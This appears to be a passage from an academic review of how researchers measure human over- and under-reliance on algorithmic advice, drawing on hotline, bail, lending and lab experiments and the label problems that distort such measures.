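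The Allegheny tool predicts foster placement, which Guerdan and colleagues list among the outcomes that appear in the data only when the hotline has opened an investigation. Opening one can therefore make harm less likely but a recorded placement more likely. They give a parallel from medicine, where enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can improve the patient's health while raising medical costs, which some tools predict in place of health.

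A mistaken override at the hotline can therefore look correct. If a worker overrides low-risk advice and the needless investigation ends in a needless placement, the placement seems to justify the override. If a worker follows low-risk advice about a child in danger, the lack of an investigation makes placement less likely, so the advice appears sound. We can't tell from theory alone whether the hotline's record makes overrides look better or worse than they were.

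### When the decision hides the outcome

With selective labels, some outcomes are missing altogether. For example, a bank might receive 1,000 loan applications, of which the AI would approve 700. The loan officer declines 100 of those 700 and funds 50 of the other 300.

| AI's advice | Officer's decision | Applications | Repayment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Fund | 600 | Yes |
| Approve | Decline | 100 | No |
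| Decline | Fund | 50 | Yes |
| Decline | Decline | 250 | No |

The officer overrode the AI 150 times, but only 50 of those overrides will ever have an outcome. A researcher can calculate the 85% agreement rate without any labels, but needs outcomes to judge the overrides. If 10 of the 50 borrowers default and 40 repay, then 40 overrides were right, 10 were wrong, and the other 100 could be either, so the share of sound overrides is between 27% and 93%.

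A researcher who drops the cases without an outcome will still get neat-looking rates. Suppose that 60 of the 600 borrowers whom both the AI and the officer approved default. Among funded loans, the AI's advice was correct in 550 cases and the officer overrode it in 10 of them, an under-reliance rate of 1.8%. The advice was wrong in 100 cases and the officer followed it in 60 of them, an over-reliance rate of 60%.

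The true rates are about 1% and 30% if all 350 declined applicants would have defaulted, and 17% and 89% if all would have repaid. The measured under-reliance is near the bottom of its range because the officer's most questionable overrides, the 100 refusals of people the AI would have approved, are not counted. Selective labels therefore make the officer look better here, whereas the intervention effect made the investigating worker look worse.

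In bail decisions, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) point out in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, the same problem arises only when the algorithm would release someone whom the judge detained. The comparison then depends on what that person would have done if released, which was never observed. If the algorithm would also detain them, there is nothing to estimate, because the number of crimes before trial is zero either way.

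Saying that "the judge detained" someone simplifies what happens in many courts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge may set bail, which the defendant then either pays or doesn't. Whether an outcome exists can therefore depend on whether the defendant can afford bail, as well as on the judge's view of the risk.

Developers have to decide how to handle the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested five ways of doing so, with three kinds of model, on bail cases from Pennsylvania. They also ask which of these approaches are legally legitimate, a question just as pressing for anyone who scores judges. A detention against the tool's advice counts as sound if the researcher assumes that every detained defendant would have missed court, and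 as under-reliance if the researcher assumes that they would all have appeared. Most methods make subtler assumptions, but the judge's score still depends partly on how the researcher fills in the missing outcomes.

### Who ends up in the data, and why

Missing outcomes would matter less if they were missing at random. If the bank had funded loans by lottery, it would still lack outcomes for the applicants who lost, but the winners would resemble them and could stand in for them. Selection bias arises because loan officers choose whom to fund. If they have rarely lent to self-employed people, the tool has few outcomes to learn from for that group, and its advice on them is likely to be worse. An officer who knows self-employed applicants well may have good grounds for overriding the tool on them, but if the officer overrides it to refuse a loan, there is no outcome to record.

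Statisticians can often correct for selection if they can see what drove it. For example, if few self-employed applicants got loans, they can give more weight to those who did. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain why this fails in many expert settings. The correction needs every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label. If all loan officers agree that a certain kind of applicant is hopeless, there are no borrowers of that kind to reweight. They add that a model trained on whatever labels exist estimates how likely an event is among people a human has already selected, rather than among people in general.

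Confounding is harder to deal with because something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose 200 families have files that look identical, so the tool gives them all the same low score. In 100 cases the caller sounds frightened, and in the other 100 the caller sounds calm. For the frightened callers' families, the rate of harm is 60% if the hotline leaves them alone and 20% if it investigates, as in the earlier example. For the calm callers' families, it is 10% if the hotline leaves them alone.

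A sensible worker investigates the frightened callers' families and screens out the rest. Later, 20 of the investigated families suffer harm, compared with 10 of the others. Investigation cut the rate of harm by two thirds among the families who received it, but it will appear to double the rate even to a researcher who carefully matches families on their files. More data of the same kind won't help, because the files don't include how the caller sounded.

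### Hidden information helps the worker and hampers the evaluator

Hearing the caller's voice gave the worker an advantage over the tool, but it also ruined the comparison. Guerdan and colleagues say that the role of hidden information depends on the kind of task. In a decision-independent task, such as guessing house prices, it can only be an opportunity. The human may know details that the model lacks, and the sale price later shows whether they helped. In a decision-dependent task, this knowledge influences who gets investigated, released or funded, so it distorts the outcomes that an evaluator would use to check whether the knowledge was useful.

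Ludwig and Mullainathan say that the judge often has a "wider" dataset (more kinds of facts) and the algorithm has a "longer" one (more past cases). They call the question of when a judge should follow the algorithm the *override problem*. They object to evaluations that treat every departure from the algorithm as a failure, and to the loose use of "algorithm aversion", behavioural science's term for people's reluctance to follow a prediction tool.

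Unexplained overrides aren't necessarily wise. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, distinguishes judges' useful private information from the irrelevant signals they also respond to. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research on Louisiana judges, whose sentences were about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it had been expected to win. A sentence influenced by a football result can look the same in a database as one influenced by a defendant's manner in court, because the recorded facts don't explain either one.

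Evaluators normally tell signal from noise by checking outcomes, but in bail cases many outcomes are missing for detained defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn against filling them in from released defendants who look similar on paper, since the judge may have detained someone for a reason that isn't on paper. Where courts assign cases to strict and lenient judges roughly at random, economists can partly overcome this problem. Without something like that random assignment, the same records can fit either the assumption that judges know best or the assumption that they add only noise.

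### When the forecast leaves out what else matters

Even if all five biases were absent and a tool gave accurate forecasts of the right outcome under each possible decision, a judge could still have good reason to override it.

A forecast of risk becomes advice only when someone sets a threshold, and setting one requires a judgment about how bad detention is compared with a new offence. A judge who regards jailing someone who has not been convicted as half as bad as a new offence should release anyone whose risk of offending is below 50%. Designers who set a tool's threshold at 30% have, in effect, treated detention as 30% as bad as a new offence.

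Now suppose 100 defendants each have a true risk of 40%. The tool advises detention, and the judge releases them all. About 40 commit new offences, so the evaluation records 40 rejections of correct advice. By the judge's weights, release did 40 units of harm and detention would have done 50. By the designers' weights, detention would have done only 30. The judge and the designers agree on the facts of these cases but place different values on a person's liberty.

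The disagreement can remain even if the forecast is certain. Suppose a perfect tool predicts that a defendant on a minor charge will miss a hearing. A judge may believe the forecast and still release the defendant, because several weeks in jail seems worse to the judge than rescheduling a hearing. When the defendant misses the hearing, the release is scored as under-reliance.

Economists call this *omitted payoff bias*, a term Jon Kleinberg and co-authors used in their 2018 study of bail decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on that study, say it arises when an algorithm's builders assume that "all that matters is the outcome being predicted". The size of the distortion depends on the decision. At sentencing, judges also consider culpability, remorse and what society thinks the offender deserves, so a forecast of reoffending covers only part of their task. Pretrial release is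 supposed to depend on the risks of flight and danger to the public, which is one reason so much of the research concentrates on it. As *Man and machine* also notes, this narrower scope reduces the problem, but it does not eliminate it.

This argument has a limit, because a judge's other aims need not be good ones. A judge who detains defendants to punish them before trial, or to avoid bad headlines, also has aims that the forecast leaves out. An institution therefore has to decide which aims may count, and sometimes the law decides for it. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, New York state law makes the risk of failing to appear the focus when judges weigh risk before trial. A New York judge who overrode an accurate forecast of that risk because of some other danger could not justify the decision just by saying that they had another aim.

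### Three reasons for the same override

Researchers sometimes use "omitted payoffs" for a poor proxy as well as for competing aims. Guerdan and colleagues noted this double meaning in 2023, and they had themselves used the term in their workshop paper for cases of abuse that both the worker and the proxy miss. Poor proxies, competing aims and missing information are worth distinguishing because each calls for a different remedy.

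**Wrong target.** The tool predicts something other than what the worker is trying to prevent. Hotline workers have told researchers that they consider a child's near-term safety, whereas the tool predicts foster placement over the next two years. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) raises the same concern about medicine, where health data measure outcomes and patients' characteristics imperfectly, and a model can reproduce or even magnify existing errors. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system that predicts clicks in the hope of identifying what people prefer, although people often click mindlessly. Even a tool that predicts harm itself has the wrong target if it forecasts harm under past practice and the worker needs a forecast of harm with no investigation.

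Ordinary reliance measures are best suited to cases where the tool predicts what the worker cares about but lacks a fact that the worker has, such as a caller's report that a violent relative has just moved back in. Guerdan and colleagues accept in their workshop paper that such evaluations work when the prediction matches the decision-maker's interests and is merely mistaken in a particular instance. Even then, the measures need an outcome that exists and that the decision did not change.

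A tool can predict the right target, and a worker can accept its forecast but also act on other aims. At the hotline, a worker might agree that a child is at low risk and still send someone because the family has no heating.

In all three situations, the log shows a low score followed by an investigation. To help tell them apart, we can vary the Oracle Test and ask which perfect forecast, if any, would change the worker's mind, rather than what worries would remain if the tool were perfect. In each case, the forecast has to be of what will happen if the hotline does nothing.

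| Reason for the override | Would a perfect forecast of the recorded event end the disagreement? | Would a perfect forecast of the true outcome end it? | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | No | Yes | Predict something closer to the true outcome |
| Right target, missing information | Yes | Yes | Give the tool the information, or leave such cases to the worker |
| Right target, other aims | No | No | Settle openly how much each aim should count |

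Applying the wrong remedy can make matters worse. If workers override a tool because it predicts placement, training it on more data will only make it better at predicting placement. A better label will not resolve a disagreement between a judge and a court administrator about how heavily to weigh the loss of liberty in detention. Getting the judge to give liberty less weight, so as to agree with the tool, would change policy, even if the institution called it training in the proper use of AI.

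In real cases, the reasons for a decision are often mixed. Judges who release young defendants despite high scores may themselves not know whether the defendants' youth changes their view of the risk or makes them merciful.

The worker may also be wrong. Distrust of algorithms, haste or a bad day can produce the same log entry as any of the three good reasons. When Guerdan and colleagues published their framework in 2023, they knew of no experiment with human participants on how to tell warranted scepticism about a misaligned model from unwarranted aversion to algorithms.

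## Lab experiments with accurate labels

Most experiments on reliance avoid these problems by design. The researcher picks questions with known answers, and a participant's decision can't change the outcome. This makes the experiments good for finding out what leads people to follow or reject advice, but it is less clear which findings would apply at a hotline.

### How the experiments are built

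In a typical experiment, people recruited through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific answer one or two dozen quick questions with an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) say they chose a nutrition task that laypeople could manage because judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit. They simulated the AI instead of training one so they could control what kind of mistakes it made and how often.

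Many researchers also pay participants for accuracy. Buçinca and her co-authors gave a $3 bonus to the top performer in each batch of participants, and Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer. These payments encourage effort and give participants the same aim as the researcher. A judge may care about a defendant's liberty as well as the risk of re-arrest, but someone paid 12 cents for each correctly classified hotel review presumably cares only about accuracy.

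Some experiments also give people the right answer after each decision. Schemmer and colleagues did so only for two practice reviews. Guerdan and colleagues describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted loan defaults and re-arrests, and in one version got immediate feedback on the outcome. People learn the task from such feedback when the label is accurate, but when the label is re-arrest they learn to predict arrests, and may come to resemble Paul, the invented expert who had learned to predict the record.

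### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suspected that people rarely examine each piece of AI advice, because this takes effort, and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. They tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick judgments and push people to think as they decide.

For each photo of a meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each list had about ten options, so a random guess would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both right 1% of the time. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

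In one condition, participants worked without the AI. In two simple designs, they saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI's confidence was low. Of the three forcing designs, one hid the suggestion until the participant clicked a button, one asked for the participant's own answer first, and one imposed a 30-second wait. Participants answered 26 questions in two blocks, with a different design in each block. The AI was wrong on three questions per block.

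The researchers recruited 260 people and kept 199 in the analysis. They removed 49 who had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who saw only designs that the paper doesn't report. The table gives the results for the first choice, which was the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
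| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. Correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 8% to 27%, a larger effect of 0.66 standard deviations. But people with no AI answered 49% of the same questions correctly.

The forcing designs also did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the simple ones. The forcing designs seem to have helped people resist bad advice but also led them to make slightly less use of good advice.

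For the full choice of ingredient and replacement, over-reliance was 30% with the simple designs and 26% with the forcing designs, a difference that was not statistically significant. This task also shows that even a lab task can have a small proxy gap. Which ingredient has the most carbohydrates is a matter of fact, but Buçinca and colleagues ranked the replacements with a formula that combined the reduction in carbohydrates with the overlap in flavour molecules. The simulated AI took its suggestions from the same ranking. The study therefore counted participants as wrong if they chose a different replacement because they thought it would taste better.

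Among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the first choice from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Participants tended to do best when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least.

If a hotline asked workers to record their own view before seeing the risk score, and they then followed the score less often, the lab effect would have carried over. An evaluation based on placements could still make this design look like a failure.

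### Explaining the advice

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues tested whether explanations help people use advice on hotel reviews. One group of 100 people saw only the AI's verdict, "fake" or "genuine". Another group of 99 also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
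| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

RAIR was 9 points higher with explanations, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.05). The small difference in RSR could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations can reduce under-reliance, and that people did not simply follow the AI more often regardless of whether it was right. But neither group met their stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone.

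The AI was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but the researchers chose eight reviews that it got right and eight that it got wrong. This gave them plenty of bad advice to study, but it also made the AI's advice no better than a coin toss. Participants who ignored the AI completely would have had an RAIR of zero, the worst possible score, and would have kept the accuracy of their first answers. In the verdict-only group, that accuracy was slightly higher on average than what participants achieved with the AI's help. The labels show that people rejected a lot of correct advice, but whether this did them any harm depended on the mix of cases that the researchers had picked.

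A poor label could also have changed the main result. The formulas for measured RAIR imply that if a random fifth of the labels had been wrong, the difference between the groups would have shrunk from about 9 points to just under 8. The result was already borderline, so the experiment might well have found no significant effect of explanations.

RAIR and RSR require people to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and her co-authors tested this same step as a forcing design, so measuring reliance this way can change it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may have anchored on their first answers, which could help explain the low RAIR, and they call their measure an approximation of real behaviour. People may follow the score more often in a workplace where it appears along with the case file.

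### Two counts of the literature

Guerdan and colleagues checked how many experiments account for problems with proxies. They started with an existing review of more than a hundred experiments published between 2018 and 2021, added work from 2022 and recent preprints, and kept only studies in which people made decisions with the help of predictions. Of these 72 studies, 66 (92%) assumed that the recorded label was the outcome of interest, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. The other six each looked at only one complication, such as hidden information, and none manipulated the effect of decisions on outcomes.

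The 92% figure measures what researchers have studied, and it doesn't mean that 66 studies are wrong. The assumptions are close to true for a task such as judging the nutrients in a meal. They are false for predicting re-arrest, yet Green and Chen's experiment on loans and re-arrest fits the same pattern.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest judging whether a finding will carry over by first asking whether decisions in the real setting affect the outcome and which biases are likely there, then asking whether the experiment used a similar kind of task. The jellybean experiment might be of some use for understanding how people estimate forest cover from satellite images, but it is a weaker guide to how they allocate tutoring, because tutoring affects students' results. This check is useful for ruling findings out, but people can still behave differently on two tasks that pass it.

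Raees and Papangelis looked at 22 more recent studies, mostly from 2023 to 2025. The participants were novices in 20 of them, and the AI was simulated in seven. About half of the studies acknowledged the limits of using laypeople or tasks outside participants' expertise. The studies averaged around 309 participants, but even a large group of novices can't show what an experienced hotline worker does with information that the tool lacks.

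The results of interventions were mixed, with seven studies reporting a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped. Those that had no clear effect include showing the AI's uncertainty and highlighting influential features, the type of explanation used for the hotel reviews. The negative group includes harder tasks, which a designer would be unlikely to introduce to improve reliance, so the totals are not a fair success rate for interventions. Raees and Papangelis also didn't record where each study's labels came from, so we can't use their review to check whether the pattern that Guerdan and colleagues found has changed.

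### When two lab tasks disagree

A finding can fail to carry over even from one lab task to another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared two common ways of testing explanations. They use "proxy task" to mean an artificial task that stands in for a real decision, in this case predicting an AI's output. The term is unrelated to proxy labels such as foster placement. Both tasks in the study had known answers.

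Both tasks used the same 24 photos of food and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, people answered the question themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Some explanations showed four similar plates, while others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

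| | Prediction task | Decision task |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

Trust and preference reversed between the two tasks. The type of explanation did not affect how well people predicted the AI's answer, but it did affect how many of the AI's mistakes they caught when making the decision themselves. A designer who ran only the prediction task would have missed this effect, and one who relied on preferences in the decision task would have chosen the ingredient list, with which people caught fewer mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

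They suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it when making a decision. A follow-up with 11 people supports this. When they did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking through their reasoning may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

Changing the participant's task reversed some of the findings, even though the labels were accurate throughout these experiments. The jobs of a hotline worker and an online participant differ much more than these two tasks did.

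### The objection from medicine

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a position paper on AI in clinics, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring people on whether they accept or reject advice misses much of how clinicians make decisions. Clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. A wrong diagnosis from the AI might still prompt a doctor to order a test or schedule a follow-up that helps the patient. An experiment that ends when the doctor names a diagnosis would record only that the AI had misled them.

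They also object that experiments give the AI an unrealistic role. In a study, a clinician reviews a case and then sees the AI's opinion. In a hospital, the same prediction might appear as an alert after the clinician has already placed the order, too late to be useful. Some uses have little to do with the decision itself, such as showing an explanation to a colleague to justify a treatment.

Part of this objection would remain even if the label were perfect. Suppose a high score leads a hotline worker to search a family's older records, and the worker finds a good reason not to investigate. The log records an override, although the score changed what the worker did and may have improved the decision. Better data on harm would help show whether the decision was sound, but not that the worker had used the score.

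Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep reliance measures but make experiments more like clinical work, for example by asking radiologists to write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient. They draw on their own studies and others' but offer no new data, so we can't tell from the paper how often accept-or-reject scoring leads to the wrong conclusion.

Researchers now use the same kind of scoring for language models. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and co-authors on models that express uncertainty measured reliance by whether people agreed with the model. But generated answers often have no fixed ground truth, as Raees and Papangelis point out. If someone keeps two paragraphs of a model's draft and rewrites the third, a researcher has to decide what counts as following the advice and what counts as correct before calculating a rate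 of over-reliance. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they may not resemble what people use the models for.

### The case for accurate labels

Despite these limits, experiments with known answers are worth running. In the carbohydrate experiment, the researchers assigned designs at random and the right answers were the same for everyone, so the forcing designs are the most plausible cause of the fall in over-reliance. Random assignment could have shown that the designs changed people's behaviour even if the labels had been poor, but accurate labels also let researchers tell whether the change was an improvement.

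Known answers also let researchers introduce mistakes deliberately and see how people respond. Researchers could not reasonably give hotline workers false scores about real children for an experiment, so they have to wait for an accident, such as the miscalculated scores that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied in Allegheny County.

Lab findings that don't depend on labels may also apply more widely than judgments of over-reliance or under-reliance. For example, if people stick to their first answer more often after writing it down, they are anchoring on it, whether they or the AI turn out to be right.

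*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combined six simulated diagnostic studies involving more than 300 medical professionals. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, they switched 28% of the time. The people who judged hotel reviews without explanations switched about 29% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that doctors' under-use of AI advice is a bigger problem than over-use. They needed the correct diagnoses to conclude this, although the switching rate can be calculated without them.

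The similarity between doctors and online participants is probably partly coincidence, because the switching rate varied widely across the six studies. Radiologists reading knee scans switched 13% of the time, while orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays switched 44% of the time, even though the AI in the X-ray study was less accurate than the average participant. Only seven specialists took part in that study, so 44% is a rough estimate, but the range suggests that a switching rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. The direction of an effect, such as people switching less after committing to an answer, is more likely to carry over than its size.

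Even the direction of a lab effect will carry over only if people disagree with the tool for similar reasons in the lab and in deployment. In the lab, someone who disagrees with the AI normally thinks its answer is wrong. A hotline worker can accept that a child is unlikely to enter foster care and still think the child is in danger tonight. An explanation that persuades people in the lab to switch to the AI's answer might do nothing for this worker, who already believes the prediction.

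For a lab result to carry over, the worker's information and experience would also have to matter less than the effect under study. A worker who has just heard a frightened caller has a reason to stick with their own judgment that a participant looking at a photo of a meal lacks. Workers also see a tool's scores for months or years, whereas most experiments measure reliance in a single session. The advice would also have to arrive at a similar point in the decision, because giving a first answer can't affect reliance where workers aren't asked for one.

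The 2020 food experiments are a reason not to assume that these conditions hold. Ratings of trust and preference also require no label, yet they reversed between two tasks that used the same photos. A study could test the first condition by keeping the cases and the advice the same and telling only some participants that the tool predicts a poor proxy for the outcome they care about. If those participants responded to a forcing design or an explanation as the others did, we would have more reason to expect the finding to hold at a hotline.

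## Lab experiments that reproduce part of the gap

A few experiments are closer to decisions made in a courtroom or at a hotline than tasks based on a photo of a meal are. Some use records from real courts and lenders, some hide information from the model, and one asks people to weigh risk against other aims. Each reproduces only part of the problem, so a finding about one reason for overriding a tool may not apply to another reason.

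### Decisions with more than one aim

Green and Chen (2020) provide the most direct test of competing aims in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They asked whether a risk score changes only how risky people think someone is, or also how much that risk counts in the decision. They analyzed data from 2,140 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, about half of whom saw pretrial cases and half applications for government home improvement loans. A tutorial explained that risk was one consideration among several. Courts also have an interest in defendants' liberty, and the government makes these loans partly to help low-income applicants who can't borrow affordably from banks.

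In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others didn't. Most participants made yes/no decisions about 30 people, and the rest estimated the risk for 40. Green and Chen kept the two tasks apart because asking the deciders about risk would have made them think about it more. They used the estimators' average for each case as a stand-in for the risk that deciders perceived. Only the estimators could earn a bonus for accuracy, so deciders had no financial reason to treat the task as pure prediction.

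| | Pretrial, no score | Pretrial, score | Loans, no score | Loans, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of estimates (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Share detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Decisions "right" by the recorded outcome | 56.7% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 70.5% |

In the loan setting, the score made people's risk estimates much more accurate and lowered them by 14 percentage points, but rejections did not fall, because people with the score also weighed risk more heavily. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had a 9% chance of rejection without the score and a 19% chance with it. Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if people had updated their estimates but weighed risk as before. The rejection rate would have fallen from about 22% to 15% instead of rising to about 23%.

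The pretrial result is more mixed. People who saw the score detained fewer of the defendants they perceived as low-risk and more of those they perceived as high-risk. In the simulations, this change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between detention rates for Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, but it also lowered detention rates for both groups and brought decisions closer to the recorded outcomes. Whether decisions got worse overall depends on how much the wider gap matters relative to the other two effects.

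Another possible explanation for the loan result is that deciders took in only part of the score. Deciders who ignored it completely would also have gone on rejecting about 22% of applicants. The analysis would have recorded this as greater aversion to risk, because the perceived risks came from other people, who had followed the score. The deciders probably didn't ignore it completely, since larger drops in estimated risk tended to go with more favourable shifts in decisions. But a separate group's estimates can't easily rule out that they used only part of it.

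This ambiguity can make reliance hard to measure. An evaluator who saw only the loan decisions would find that the score had barely changed the rejection rate, and might conclude that people under-relied on it. But people who believed the score and became more cautious about risk could have made the same decisions. Asking participants might not settle the question, because those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, even though, by Green and Chen's analysis, they gave risk more weight.

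Experts also respond to scores. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to incarcerate one of high status. The experiment didn't collect the judges' own estimates of risk, so it can't show whether the assessment changed those estimates or how much weight the judges gave them.

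### Predicting the record

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an earlier experiment that left out competing aims and was not designed to test a wrong target or missing information. In it, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant would be re-arrested or miss a court date, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. They earned up to $2 extra for matching the recorded outcomes. Real tools use the same proxies, but participants did not have to consider a proxy gap because their task was to predict the proxy.

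On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, participants' pretrial estimates averaged 0.750 without the score and 0.774 with it, while the score alone reached 0.803. In one version, participants saw the true record after every estimate, but their average was 0.751, no better than that of people who never saw the score. After the first case, they made more estimates of 0% or 100%, apparently because every outcome they saw was either yes or no. Forty rounds of feedback didn't make them experts at predicting the record, like Paul, although years in a job still might.

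The best estimates came from people who answered alone, then again after seeing the score. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) also tested the step of answering alone first. Their 531 participants predicted whether offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years. Those who first recorded their own estimate ended up an average of 13 points from the tool's estimate, compared with 16 points for those who saw it straight away. In the carbohydrate experiment by Buçinca and her co-authors, designs that included this step made people less likely to follow wrong advice.

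So even the direction of a lab effect may not carry over to another task. The two results don't directly contradict each other, though, because Fogliato and his co-authors measured how close participants' predictions were to all the advice, not just the wrong advice. When they looked at yes/no predictions, the two groups agreed with the tool equally often.

The form of the question also changed how much people seemed to rely on the tool. Participants gave both a probability and a yes/no prediction, but saw only a probability from the tool. On average, they moved their own estimate 37% of the way towards the tool's. They changed their yes/no answer only 10% of the time, and their agreement with the tool rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. To calculate that agreement, the researchers had to convert the tool's probabilities into yes or no at a threshold of 50%. Participants didn't use the same threshold,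 and predicted re-arrest in 26% of cases where they had put the chance below 50%. With a numerical score, even agreement and switching can vary with the threshold chosen.

Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that re-arrest may be a racially biased measure of offending. They reply that their participants were asked about re-arrest itself. That reply is fair for the experiment, but judges also have to decide how much they can infer about offending from a forecast of re-arrest.

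Their data also include real judges' decisions on whether to incarcerate these offenders, which involve competing aims. Each step up in the seriousness of the offence was associated with 63% higher odds of incarceration, but only 5% higher odds that participants would predict re-arrest. The difference is clearest in the drug cases.

| Drug offenders | Incarcerated | Re-arrested within three years |
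|---|---|---|
| Charged with a felony | 68% | 47% |
| Charged with a misdemeanour | 21% | 45% |

If these sentences were scored as predictions of re-arrest, they would include at least 21 false alarms for every 100 felony offenders, because judges incarcerated 68 and only 47 were re-arrested. They would also miss at least 24 re-arrests for every 100 misdemeanour offenders. Even judges with perfect foresight would make at least this many errors if they sentenced at the same rates. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines ask judges to consider the gravity of the crime as well as the offender's record, so much of this apparent error may come from judges following the guidelines.

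This is a comparison of existing records, not an experiment on judges, and the judges knew more about each case than the participants did. It avoids the missing outcomes that complicate bail research because the three-year re-arrest period began when an offender left prison or started community supervision, so people who went to prison also have a re-arrest record.

### Information hidden from the model

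Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, deliberately withheld information from a model. They asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of houses in an unnamed US town with the model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each house, three of which the researchers had removed from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This reduced the model's accuracy from 81% to 70%.

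All participants practised on 12 houses, seeing the real price after each prediction, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. One group was not told what information the model lacked. A second was told once, at the start, and a third also had the missing facts highlighted for every house.

Participants' predictions were about $17,800 closer to the sale price than the model's. But every group had the model's help, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done as well without it. The notices didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and the single notice reduced it among people with less experience browsing for homes. Even without a notice, people had learned to use the bathrooms and the materials rating to correct the model.

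The constant reminders did change how experienced participants made their predictions, which became easier to explain as a combination of the model's prediction and the facts it lacked. Without the reminders, experienced participants seemed to rely more on their own reading of all the facts, and some dismissed the model altogether. One, who had received the single notice, wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", especially as they were missing information. This participant treated the missing information as a reason to ignore the model's predictions, when it was a good reason to adjust them.

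In this experiment, the model and the participants both predict the sale price, so a participant who corrects the model because of an extra bathroom is scored fairly. The hidden facts were also unusually easy to use because they appeared on the screen as numbers or short labels. A caller's fear, by contrast, has to be judged from their voice. Holstein and colleagues point to a 2022 experiment by Hemmer and co-authors as an exception to the usual tables of facts, because its participants could also look at pictures of the houses. That experiment is also a case of missing information, and they cite it among studies showing that people can make good use of context when they have a model's advice.

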